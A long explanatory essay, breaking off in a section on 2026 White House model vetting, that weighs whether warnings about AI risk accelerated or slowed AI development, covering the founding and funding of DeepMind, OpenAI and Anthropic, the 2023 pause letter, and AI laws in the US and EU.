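# How AI risk advocacy has slowed AI development, weighed against its hype and talent costs

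## The charge that warnings about AI sped it up

On February 3, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is trying to build it. Yudkowsky, who founded a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks a machine far smarter than people would kill everyone on Earth, and wants an international treaty to stop anyone from making one. In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the London start-up DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

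Altman was at least partly teasing, and he also joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. But Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian critical of both men, agreed with the substance of the remark and wrote a long critique based on it, Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that nobody has done more to start the race for AGI than the people who say it will end in disaster, and that without them there would probably be no race today.

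The charge is that risk advocacy has led to more capabilities work and a more advanced frontier than there would otherwise have been. Risk advocacy here means any public or private effort to persuade people that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, whether by letters, books, research, lobbying or resignations. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including unreleased ones.

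Yudkowsky's early career complicates the first of those terms. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that his organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 with the stated mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and kept that wording until 2007. The topics of a mailing list he started in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the hypothetical point when an AI begins to redesign itself and soon surpasses human intelligence. So for some years he was enthusiastic about building such an AI, with conditions. Part of what Altman thanked him for was probably his promotion of AGI, which would have drawn people in with or without the warnings.

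Critics have described three ways in which warnings might speed up AI development: they advertise the technology, they draw in people who end up building it, and they prompt worried founders and donors to start or fund AI companies. The evidence is much better for the third than for the first.

### Warnings as advertising

Warning people that a technology could end humanity also tells them that it is extraordinarily powerful, and an investor or an ambitious student may remember only the power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed in a column about AI's makers that people who predict doom and boosters such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agree that AI is gigantically powerful. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, called this view self-serving because it puts its holders' own work at the center of the universe. The column's best example was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,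 which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, had said that otherwise things would go "really, really great", and had by then raised $7.3 billion.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic deliberately uses the danger of AI as a selling point. To Vima reported that people inside the company describe its brand strategy as presenting it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that the strategy reached the public in a Super Bowl campaign mocking OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot. But this marketing, which relies on a reputation for safety, mostly wins customers from other AI companies. A business that switches from ChatGPT to Claude does not advance the frontier of AI by switching, although the revenue may pay for Anthropic's next model.

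Nobody has measured how much the warnings sped up AI through hype. The Axios column argues from what warnings imply, and it doesn't identify any investor who put money into AI because of a prediction of extinction. The timing doesn't support the charge either. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the "arms race" among OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the warnings were already two decades old. A product that anyone could try for free seems a more likely cause than warnings that most people had ignored all that time.

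DeepMind's early fundraising also suggests that talk of world-changing machines doesn't draw in money by itself. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, pitched investors in 2010 on a company that would build machines able to think, and almost all of them turned him down. *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, finds their refusal reasonable because the company had no product, revenue, or path to revenue, and a founder without relevant experience.

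The self-interest explanation also does not fit everyone who gives the warning. Amodei has a company to promote, but Yudkowsky, who has books to sell but no AI, wants the AI companies shut down.

A narrower version of the charge still holds. Long before there was any product, the warnings brought the idea of AGI to a few people who were inclined to act on it. Whether that sped up AI development depends on who those people were and what they did next.

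### Recruits

In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, the reporter says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began writing it in 2010 to teach his ideas about clear reasoning. Some of its young readers went to work for his institute, and others took jobs at companies like OpenAI and Google.

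A second stream came from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers. According to another New York Times article, quoted by Torres, it "beat the drum so loudly" about AGI that many young people decided to work on it. By the same account, every major AI company shows some of the movement's influence, many employ believers, and many of Anthropic's first employees were effective altruists.

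Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, told TIME that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what its risks were, to see how they reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted people who could think comfortably about things beyond the current state of the art. The warning tested the seriousness of applicants like Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer. She said that her conversations with Legg had left her worried about her children's future, but she still took the job.

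Amodei's own case has the largest stakes. Torres counts him as an effective altruist, and he worried about AI's dangers well before he ran a company. At OpenAI, he and several of his future Anthropic co-founders helped build GPT-3, the 2020 language model whose successor, GPT-3.5, powered the first ChatGPT. If worry about AI brought that group to OpenAI, the warnings contributed to the product that set off the boom.

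It is harder to say how much this recruitment sped up AI. None of these accounts includes a count of the recruits who do capabilities work, and some surely joined to work on safety. The two kinds of work are sometimes hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers started out partly as safety research, and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell. OpenAI and Google would also have filled their engineering posts without these recruits. For an ordinary hire, the speed-up is only the difference between that person and the next candidate, which is likely small. It could be large for someone who sets a company's direction, so the talent charge depends on perhaps a few dozen people.

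Legg is one of those people, but the case that Yudkowsky drew him into AI is weak. Legg told TIME that he formed his forecast of an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and began a doctorate in 2003. He did contribute to Yudkowsky's mailing list, and he later called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". But the book that set him on this path promised a kind of utopia, and it would have been there to influence him even if nobody had warned about AI.

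Some people persuaded by the same arguments refused to build AI or quit building it. A fair estimate of how much talent the warnings brought into AI development would subtract these people, but critics who make this charge generally do not.

### Founders and funders

The best-documented part of the charge concerns how AI companies were founded and funded. In 2006, Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promises and dangers of AGI, with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a technology investor. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first major investor. Torres adds that Hassabis followed Thiel home after the conference to ask for money and got $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced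 that AI was dangerous, invested the next year. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

The refusals that count against the hype charge support this one. Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", so another backer like Thiel was not readily available, and the introduction may well have mattered a good deal. It is less clear whether the *warnings* mattered. Thiel had co-founded the conference, and its program had plenty of room for Kurzweil's optimism, so Hassabis might still have met him there without any talks about danger. It is also unclear what would have happened if the founders had failed to raise money that year. They might have found a backer in 2012, gone to Google directly, or stayed at their universities.

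OpenAI's founding is better documented because Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of May 25, 2015, in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November, the month before OpenAI launched, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the organization released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI has since published the email containing that proposal.

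Musk told the same story in court in April 2026. He testified that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's existence to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had once called him a "specieist", someone who favors his own species (Fortune, 2026). Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was becoming a main funder of AI safety work, gave another $30 million in 2017.

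A less flattering reading is that the founders were mainly concerned with who would control AI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes founders who feared that one technology giant would monopolize the most powerful AI, and who were soon consumed by a struggle for control. By 2017, OpenAI's executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator". The trial did not settle which motive was the real one, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. The two motives also overlap, since it matters a great deal who controls AI if it might be catastrophic.

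Altman's email contains the reasoning that led from a warning about AI to a company building it. The belief that AI is dangerous is, by itself, a reason to stop building it. It becomes a reason to build only when combined with the belief that nobody can stop it, which leaves only the choice of who builds it first. Much of the first belief came from Yudkowsky, but the second was Altman's own conclusion, and he would have acted differently had he concluded that AI could be stopped. The critics are right that the warnings contributed, but they tend to blame the people who gave them for the whole result.

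Anthropic's founding in 2021 repeated the pattern. Amodei and six colleagues had left OpenAI over safety concerns to start a competitor, although To Vima reports that personal grievances also contributed to the split. According to Torres, Tallinn invested $25 million and led the first large funding round, worth $124 million, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another donor to effective altruist causes, also invested. The team from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also supported the movement, led a much bigger round in 2022.

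Tallinn told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and so have some influence over companies that would exist regardless. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, and he now thinks the plan failed.

His defense holds if indifferent investors would have funded the company without him. In that case, his money changed who had a say in the company but didn't speed anything up. Otherwise, the charge against him holds, because his money displaced nobody and helped the company get started. The charge looks closer to the truth for DeepMind in 2011, after all those refusals. His defense is easier to believe for Anthropic in 2021, because its founders had just built the best-known language model in the world. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced*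 also reports that Hassabis, the head of a direct rival, was an early investor.

Musk offers no such defense. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later announced a new AI company, xAI.

### What the charge leaves open

The introductions, investments and emails are established facts, and nobody seriously disputes that people afraid of AI helped to start or pay for all three companies. The claim that AI arrived sooner as a result is an inference, though it may be a good one. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, but released a chatbot only after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted one. That suggests AI would have arrived later without OpenAI. However, chips kept getting cheaper and anyone could use the transformer, so someone else would eventually have built similar systems. The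 disagreement is about how much longer that would have taken, and no source gives a defensible date.

Claims that warnings slowed AI deserve the same suspicion as claims that they sped it up. Critics can cite DeepMind's first investor as evidence of acceleration, and defenders can cite a bill in a legislature as evidence of delay, but neither example alone shows that frontier AI arrived sooner or later. A strong claim of delay needs evidence that something stopped or started later than its developers intended, that it would have gone ahead on time without the warnings, and that frontier AI arrived later as a result.

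An ordinary delay shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a family plans to leave for the beach at nine, but a neighbor warns them about a storm, and they hesitate until eleven. Changing a flat tire would have kept them until ten anyway, so leaving at ten is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the warning. The neighbor is responsible for one hour of the two, and that half is the *attribution share*. The road turns out to be clear and the family skips its usual stop for lunch, so they reach the beach only half an hour late. *Persistence* is the part of a delay that remains at the end, here a quarter. The warning therefore delayed their departure by an hour and their arrival by perhaps fifteen minutes.

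AI development can be delayed for reasons other than safety, and developers can sometimes make up the lost time. A company may postpone a model because it is short of chips or because the model isn't very good, and mention safety when it explains the delay. A bill may fail in committee for reasons unrelated to extinction. When a training run stops, engineers can still fix their code, prepare the next run or work on something else, and a competitor may reach the same point in the meantime. A two-month stop at one company could therefore delay the frontier by two months, by a week, or not at all.

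The same discounts apply to speed-ups. If DeepMind would have found another backer a year later, then Yudkowsky's introduction brought the company forward by only a year, and he is not to blame for everything it did afterward. If the price of chips determined how fast AI progressed after that, some of that year's lead had already been lost by the time ChatGPT appeared. Adding up delays and speed-ups makes sense only after discounting both, because a month's pause at one laboratory is not the same as a month's delay to AI as a whole.

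Warnings about AI can slow its development in several ways. Most directly, a developer can voluntarily pause training a model. Legislators and regulators can make delay compulsory or make development more expensive. Companies can promise to hold back any model that turns out to be dangerous, and then keep the promise. The public can come to oppose the technology and the data centers it runs on. Researchers can refuse or quit capabilities work.

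## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The most famous call for a voluntary pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. It asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should order one if the companies did not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them.

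The Future of Life Institute asked for less than many people remember. Companies could keep selling and refining their existing models, and most AI research could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The letter had not defined a model's power, so the institute suggested measuring it by the computation used in training. Since companies could still prepare for their next models, even a fully observed pause might have delayed the most advanced models by less than six months.

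The institute's founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Both signed, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also lists the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, as signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have granted the request, did not sign.

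Counts of the signatures differ. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on March 29, and Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 two days later in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, an issue of the institute's newsletter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) put the total above 50,000 in about May in *Why They're Worried*. Olsson (2023) gave 33,002 on August 16 in *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, and the counter on the letter's web page stood at 31,810 on August 3, 2026. The institute may have removed names it could not verify, because the letter leaked early and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. The total matters less than it seems to because the pause depended on a handful of companies.

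### Whether any company stopped

No major company announced a pause. In March, an Anthropic spokesperson called the debate "helpful" without promising anything. Hurst (2023) observed in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that Meta had since released Llama 2 and Anthropic had released Claude 2. Neither release technically defied the letter, because neither model was more powerful than GPT-4. Google came closer to defying it. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Google was developing Gemini and would probably have its most powerful AI system to date later that year.

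For several months, OpenAI apparently did what the letter asked. On April 13, Altman told an audience at MIT that an earlier draft of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. On May 16 he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start training it within the next six months, and on June 8 he said OpenAI was "nowhere close". If OpenAI kept to the plan he described to the senators, it did not start training GPT-5 until mid-November at the earliest, almost eight months after the letter.

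The letter probably deserves little or no credit for that. Altman said OpenAI was still looking for the new ideas it thought GPT-5 needed and had a lot of work to do before it could start. He also said that spring that the era of ever-larger models had ended (Meyer, 2023). According to The Decoder, OpenAI also had little commercial need to rush out a replacement for GPT-4, which was new and could be used to build many products. OpenAI had already waited about six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so a long gap before the next model was not unusual.

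Two pieces of evidence point weakly the other way, but neither shows that OpenAI changed its schedule. In February, Morgan Stanley inferred from Nvidia's graphics card sales that GPT-5 was already in training. If that was right, OpenAI must have stopped before Altman's denial in April, and the letter would be an obvious possible cause. But the bank was guessing, and Altman knew what his own company was doing. Altman also said in June that safety audits were among the things that had to come before GPT-5, and public pressure may have made those audits more thorough.

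In late March, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a plug-in for browsing the internet, and Altman complained that the letter had ignored the safety issues such additions raised. He had a point, since a limit on training new models does not restrict what companies add to existing ones.

Musk had started a competitor to OpenAI before he asked OpenAI to pause. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a Nevada business filing shows that he founded X.AI on March 9, about two weeks before the date of the letter. The filing became public in mid-April. That month, the Financial Times reported that he was talking to investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to Fortune's (2023) report on his July 12 announcement of the company. A lawyer for OpenAI confronted Musk with the letter at their trial in 2026. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial,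 wrote that Musk had signed the letter shortly before incorporating xAI, but according to the filing, he incorporated the company first.

So the letter cannot have given Musk the idea for the company. He may have liked that a pause would let a latecomer catch up, although he is not known to have written this at the time. Either way, Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, added a developer to the race during the six months when he had asked the others to pause.

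### What the signatories expected

Most signatories did not expect a pause. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors, engineers and company heads.

Almost none of these signatories signed with much hope that the companies would stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected them to. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears and worried more about disinformation, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. They shared a belief that AI was moving too fast, and they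 wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice.

Some thought the letter might still help inside the companies. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, said it gave them "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was less hopeful, because no company could trust its rivals to stop too.

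The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. But the students did the interviews in the spring of 2023, when a pause was still possible, so the people they interviewed were not making excuses for a failure. The answers also make it harder to credit risk advocacy with the letter's influence, because some of that influence came from experts who did not fear a catastrophe and signed for other reasons.

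Tegmark gave a similar account, but only after the six months were up. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim had been to "legitimize" a discussion that people were avoiding for fear of looking like Luddites, and he was "overwhelmed" by its success. This account is convenient, since everyone had turned down the request, and the institute had called a pause by the competing companies "the central hope" in its FAQs, published nine days after the letter. Still, people often ask for things they don't expect to get, and the interviews make Tegmark's version easier to believe. On his account, the letter succeeded if it changed what the public and governments did.

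### Credit for the alarm that followed

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what followed in the next few months: congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, and polls showing widespread concern.

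The technology itself, rather than the letter, may explain the new attention to AI's risks. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and GPT-4 arrived in the same month as the letter. Anyone who had tried them could wonder where AI was heading without having read the letter. Good Morning America, reporting on Altman's Senate appearance, attributed the attention to breakthroughs like ChatGPT. Those breakthroughs also partly prompted the letter. Tegmark said that GPT-4 had shown abilities most experts had thought were decades away.

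An earlier warning from the same circle supports this explanation. In 2017 the institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, which warned that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. More than 5,000 scientists signed them, according to Akhil's newsletter, but no international summit followed. By the time the 2023 letter repeated the warning almost word for word, readers could try the technology for themselves.

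ChatGPT is only part of the explanation, however. In the four months after its release, the industry's most visible response was to speed up. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when he launched a search engine built on the technology, and a manager at Google declared a "code red". People were paying attention to AI, but someone still had to persuade them that the companies might be going too fast. The letter may have persuaded some of them, though its influence varies from one event to the next.

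The polls are the weakest evidence in the letter's favor. Tegmark cited one from September in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and the institute cited a figure of 80% who did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* argued that the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. But neither Tegmark nor the institute compared these figures with opinion just before the letter, and even with that comparison, the letter's effect would be hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which came out the same month. The letter probably influenced what pollsters asked more than how people answered, since pollsters had little reason to ask about a pause until somebody famous proposed one.

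The evidence that the letter led to the White House meetings is not much stronger. The administration called in the heads of technology companies and that July obtained voluntary safety commitments from them. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, dismissed the commitments as "not nearly up to the task". The companies' products were reason enough for the meetings, and neither Axios nor the institute identifies an official who acted because of the letter.

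The connection is easier to see in legislatures. Hurst reports that the letter came up in a US Senate hearing and drew a formal reply from the European Parliament. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, testified beside Altman on May 16 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman's assurance also covered six months, the same length of time as the pause the letter had proposed, so he was probably responding to it. The letter may therefore have helped prompt the head of the leading AI company to disclose his training plans to the Senate. But Altman was worth questioning because he had released ChatGPT.

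Two weeks after that hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The March letter may have made this easier by showing that respectable people could say such things in public, but the three men needed little encouragement, since worry about AI had helped to start or fund all their companies. Signing also required no sacrifice, because the statement did not ask anyone to stop developing AI or to do anything else in particular. When Musk announced xAI in July, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising the new company.

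The statement's effect on political language is clearer than its effect on the companies. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of a possible risk of extinction from AI in her annual State of the Union address. In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed her remark as a sign of urgency. Even if ChatGPT explains why she was talking about AI at all, a chatbot does not by itself suggest human extinction. People had to argue for that risk, so risk advocacy deserves much of the credit for her mentioning it.

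ChatGPT and the warnings about AI also share the credit for the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", the same narrow class of systems that the letter was about. Dozens of governments probably wouldn't have sent delegations without ChatGPT, and Britain might have held a conference about investment and productivity instead if there had been no warnings. Aguirre told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was now the best bet for slowing AI down, a more modest goal than the one he had started with. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries promised to cooperate on developing AI safely, but no company had to delay a training run because of it.

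Other signatories disagreed about how much this had achieved. Russell compared humanity before the letter to someone who answers an email announcing an alien invasion with an out-of-office message, and thought governments had finally begun to respond. Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. Marcus was closer to the truth about measures that could have slowed a developer during the six months the letter had asked for, though laws did come later.

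### Whether the letter backfired

Some critics think the letter sped AI up. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* concluded that the pause was "more like a firing gun", because in the following six months OpenAI released new capabilities, Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI, and almost every start-up tried to add a chatbot to its pitch. The letter may have had this effect by feeding the hype about AI, as Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said it did on the day most people heard of it. That same day, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that it would help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

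The institute replied to the charge of hype that AI systems already rivaled people at many tasks and that the leading companies openly intended to build AGI. This is a good defense of the letter's accuracy, but it does not address the possibility that an accurate warning could attract investors as effectively as an exaggerated one.

A better answer is that Nadella had announced his race, Google had declared its emergency and Musk had registered his company before the letter appeared. By March 2023, most investors already knew that AI might be very valuable. Everything on Gizmodo's list could be expected after ChatGPT's success, with or without the letter. Gizmodo does not name a company that moved faster because of the letter, and the letter's admirers cannot name one that stopped.

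Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had an AI company to protect, but Altman's reaction partly supports his view. Altman, whose cooperation mattered most, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and the mistake about GPT-5 in the early draft made it easy for him to dismiss.

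If the letter alienated developers, the damage did not last. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement about two months later, and in July 2026 employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported. Kuipers's explanation for the refusal to pause in 2023 is also simpler than Hoffman's. A more tactful letter would still have asked each company to stop without assurance that the others would stop too.

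By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) had given up on asking companies to pause. In *The Pause Letter*, he wrote that they had, if anything, sped up, and were investing vast sums in infrastructure to train even larger models. He thought they had shown that their main commitment was to speed and to beating one another, and that lawmakers would have to force them to be careful.

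## Laws and regulators

A legislature can force a company to wait, which the signatories of the 2023 letter could not do. But turning a warning into a binding rule takes several steps. Someone persuades a politician to care and helps draft a bill, opponents get the bill amended, a governor or president signs it, and an agency enforces it. Warnings about AI have led to laws in California, New York and the European Union. The provision that could slow a developer most, a ban on releasing a model until it is safe, has usually been dropped during this process, leaving a duty to publish or report information.

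### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed the first American rule aimed at frontier models on October 30, 2023. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a chip). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model.

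Risk advocates helped shape the order. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft it, some months after Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biological risks. But much of the order dealt with privacy, discrimination and jobs, and Biden would probably have signed an order on those subjects anyway.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The order had not held back any model, so revoking it did not allow any new releases. But the government lost its main legal means of learning about large training runs in advance, which it would need in order to stop one.

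### California and New York

California came closer to a rule that could delay a model. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

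Legislators weakened the bill that August by dropping a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and by limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Several of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that he had mixed feelings about the bill because a law written too early could burden companies with pointless requirements and miss the most important risks. The bill kept its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and both houses passed it.

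Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Developers would still have made the first judgment about whether their models were safe, so it is hard to say whether the law would have delayed any of them.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, delays or stops. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model,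 but a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised to stop at some level of danger now has a legal reason to keep that promise. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path in less time. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Its main remaining requirements are that developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

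Risk advocacy is mostly responsible for these state laws. Advocates helped write SB 1047, and the laws that followed it would probably not exist without it. Amodei says that his company, Anthropic, helped pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. He says transparency was all that seemed possible at the time, and he now wants the government to be able to block a release. By his account, the laws Anthropic supported were meant to prepare for stricter ones rather than to slow anyone down.

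### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025. Developers have to document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and can order a model off the market.

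The best evidence that advocates influenced the Act comes from before ChatGPT's release. The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include these models, and EU governments were adding them to the text by the spring of 2022. ChatGPT's release explains much of the attention that followed the 2023 letter, but it came too late to have prompted this change.

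The Act nearly lost these duties in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves. The final version kept them, but it leaves many of the details to a code of practice that companies may decline to sign. Meta declined, and predicted that the code would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, weakened a different part of the Act. According to The National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for some, to December 2027, and by a year for others, to August 2028. These include systems that screen job applicants and assess who should get a loan. The delay matters to the people these systems are used to evaluate, but it has little effect on frontier AI development.

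Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not start enforcing the duties for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so the threat of fines can't explain much of what developers did before then.

### Late launches and compliance costs

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products, but mostly because of privacy and competition laws rather than AI laws. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to Americans in March 2023 and to the European Union only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month that spring. Meta put off its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to training on people's posts. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and the company blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for the delay.

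None of these delays counts as an effect of risk advocacy. Privacy regulators were worried about personal data, and the duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. The delays also did not slow frontier development, because the companies had already built the products and were selling them elsewhere.

Complying probably costs too little to slow a leading developer. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 to verify compliance. That is a noticeable expense for a small company selling hiring software. The estimate does not cover frontier models, but their developers already had safety teams and published frameworks before the laws required them, so the added work is mostly paperwork.

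### The White House starts vetting models

The longest delays clearly connected to AI's dangers came from the Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its officials spent 2025 arguing that regulation would give China an advantage, but the White House changed its thinking in April 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations.

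Trump was due to sign an order on vetting AI models on May 21, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he wanted to avoid anything that might "get in the way of that lead" (PBS). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the cancellation to calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser.

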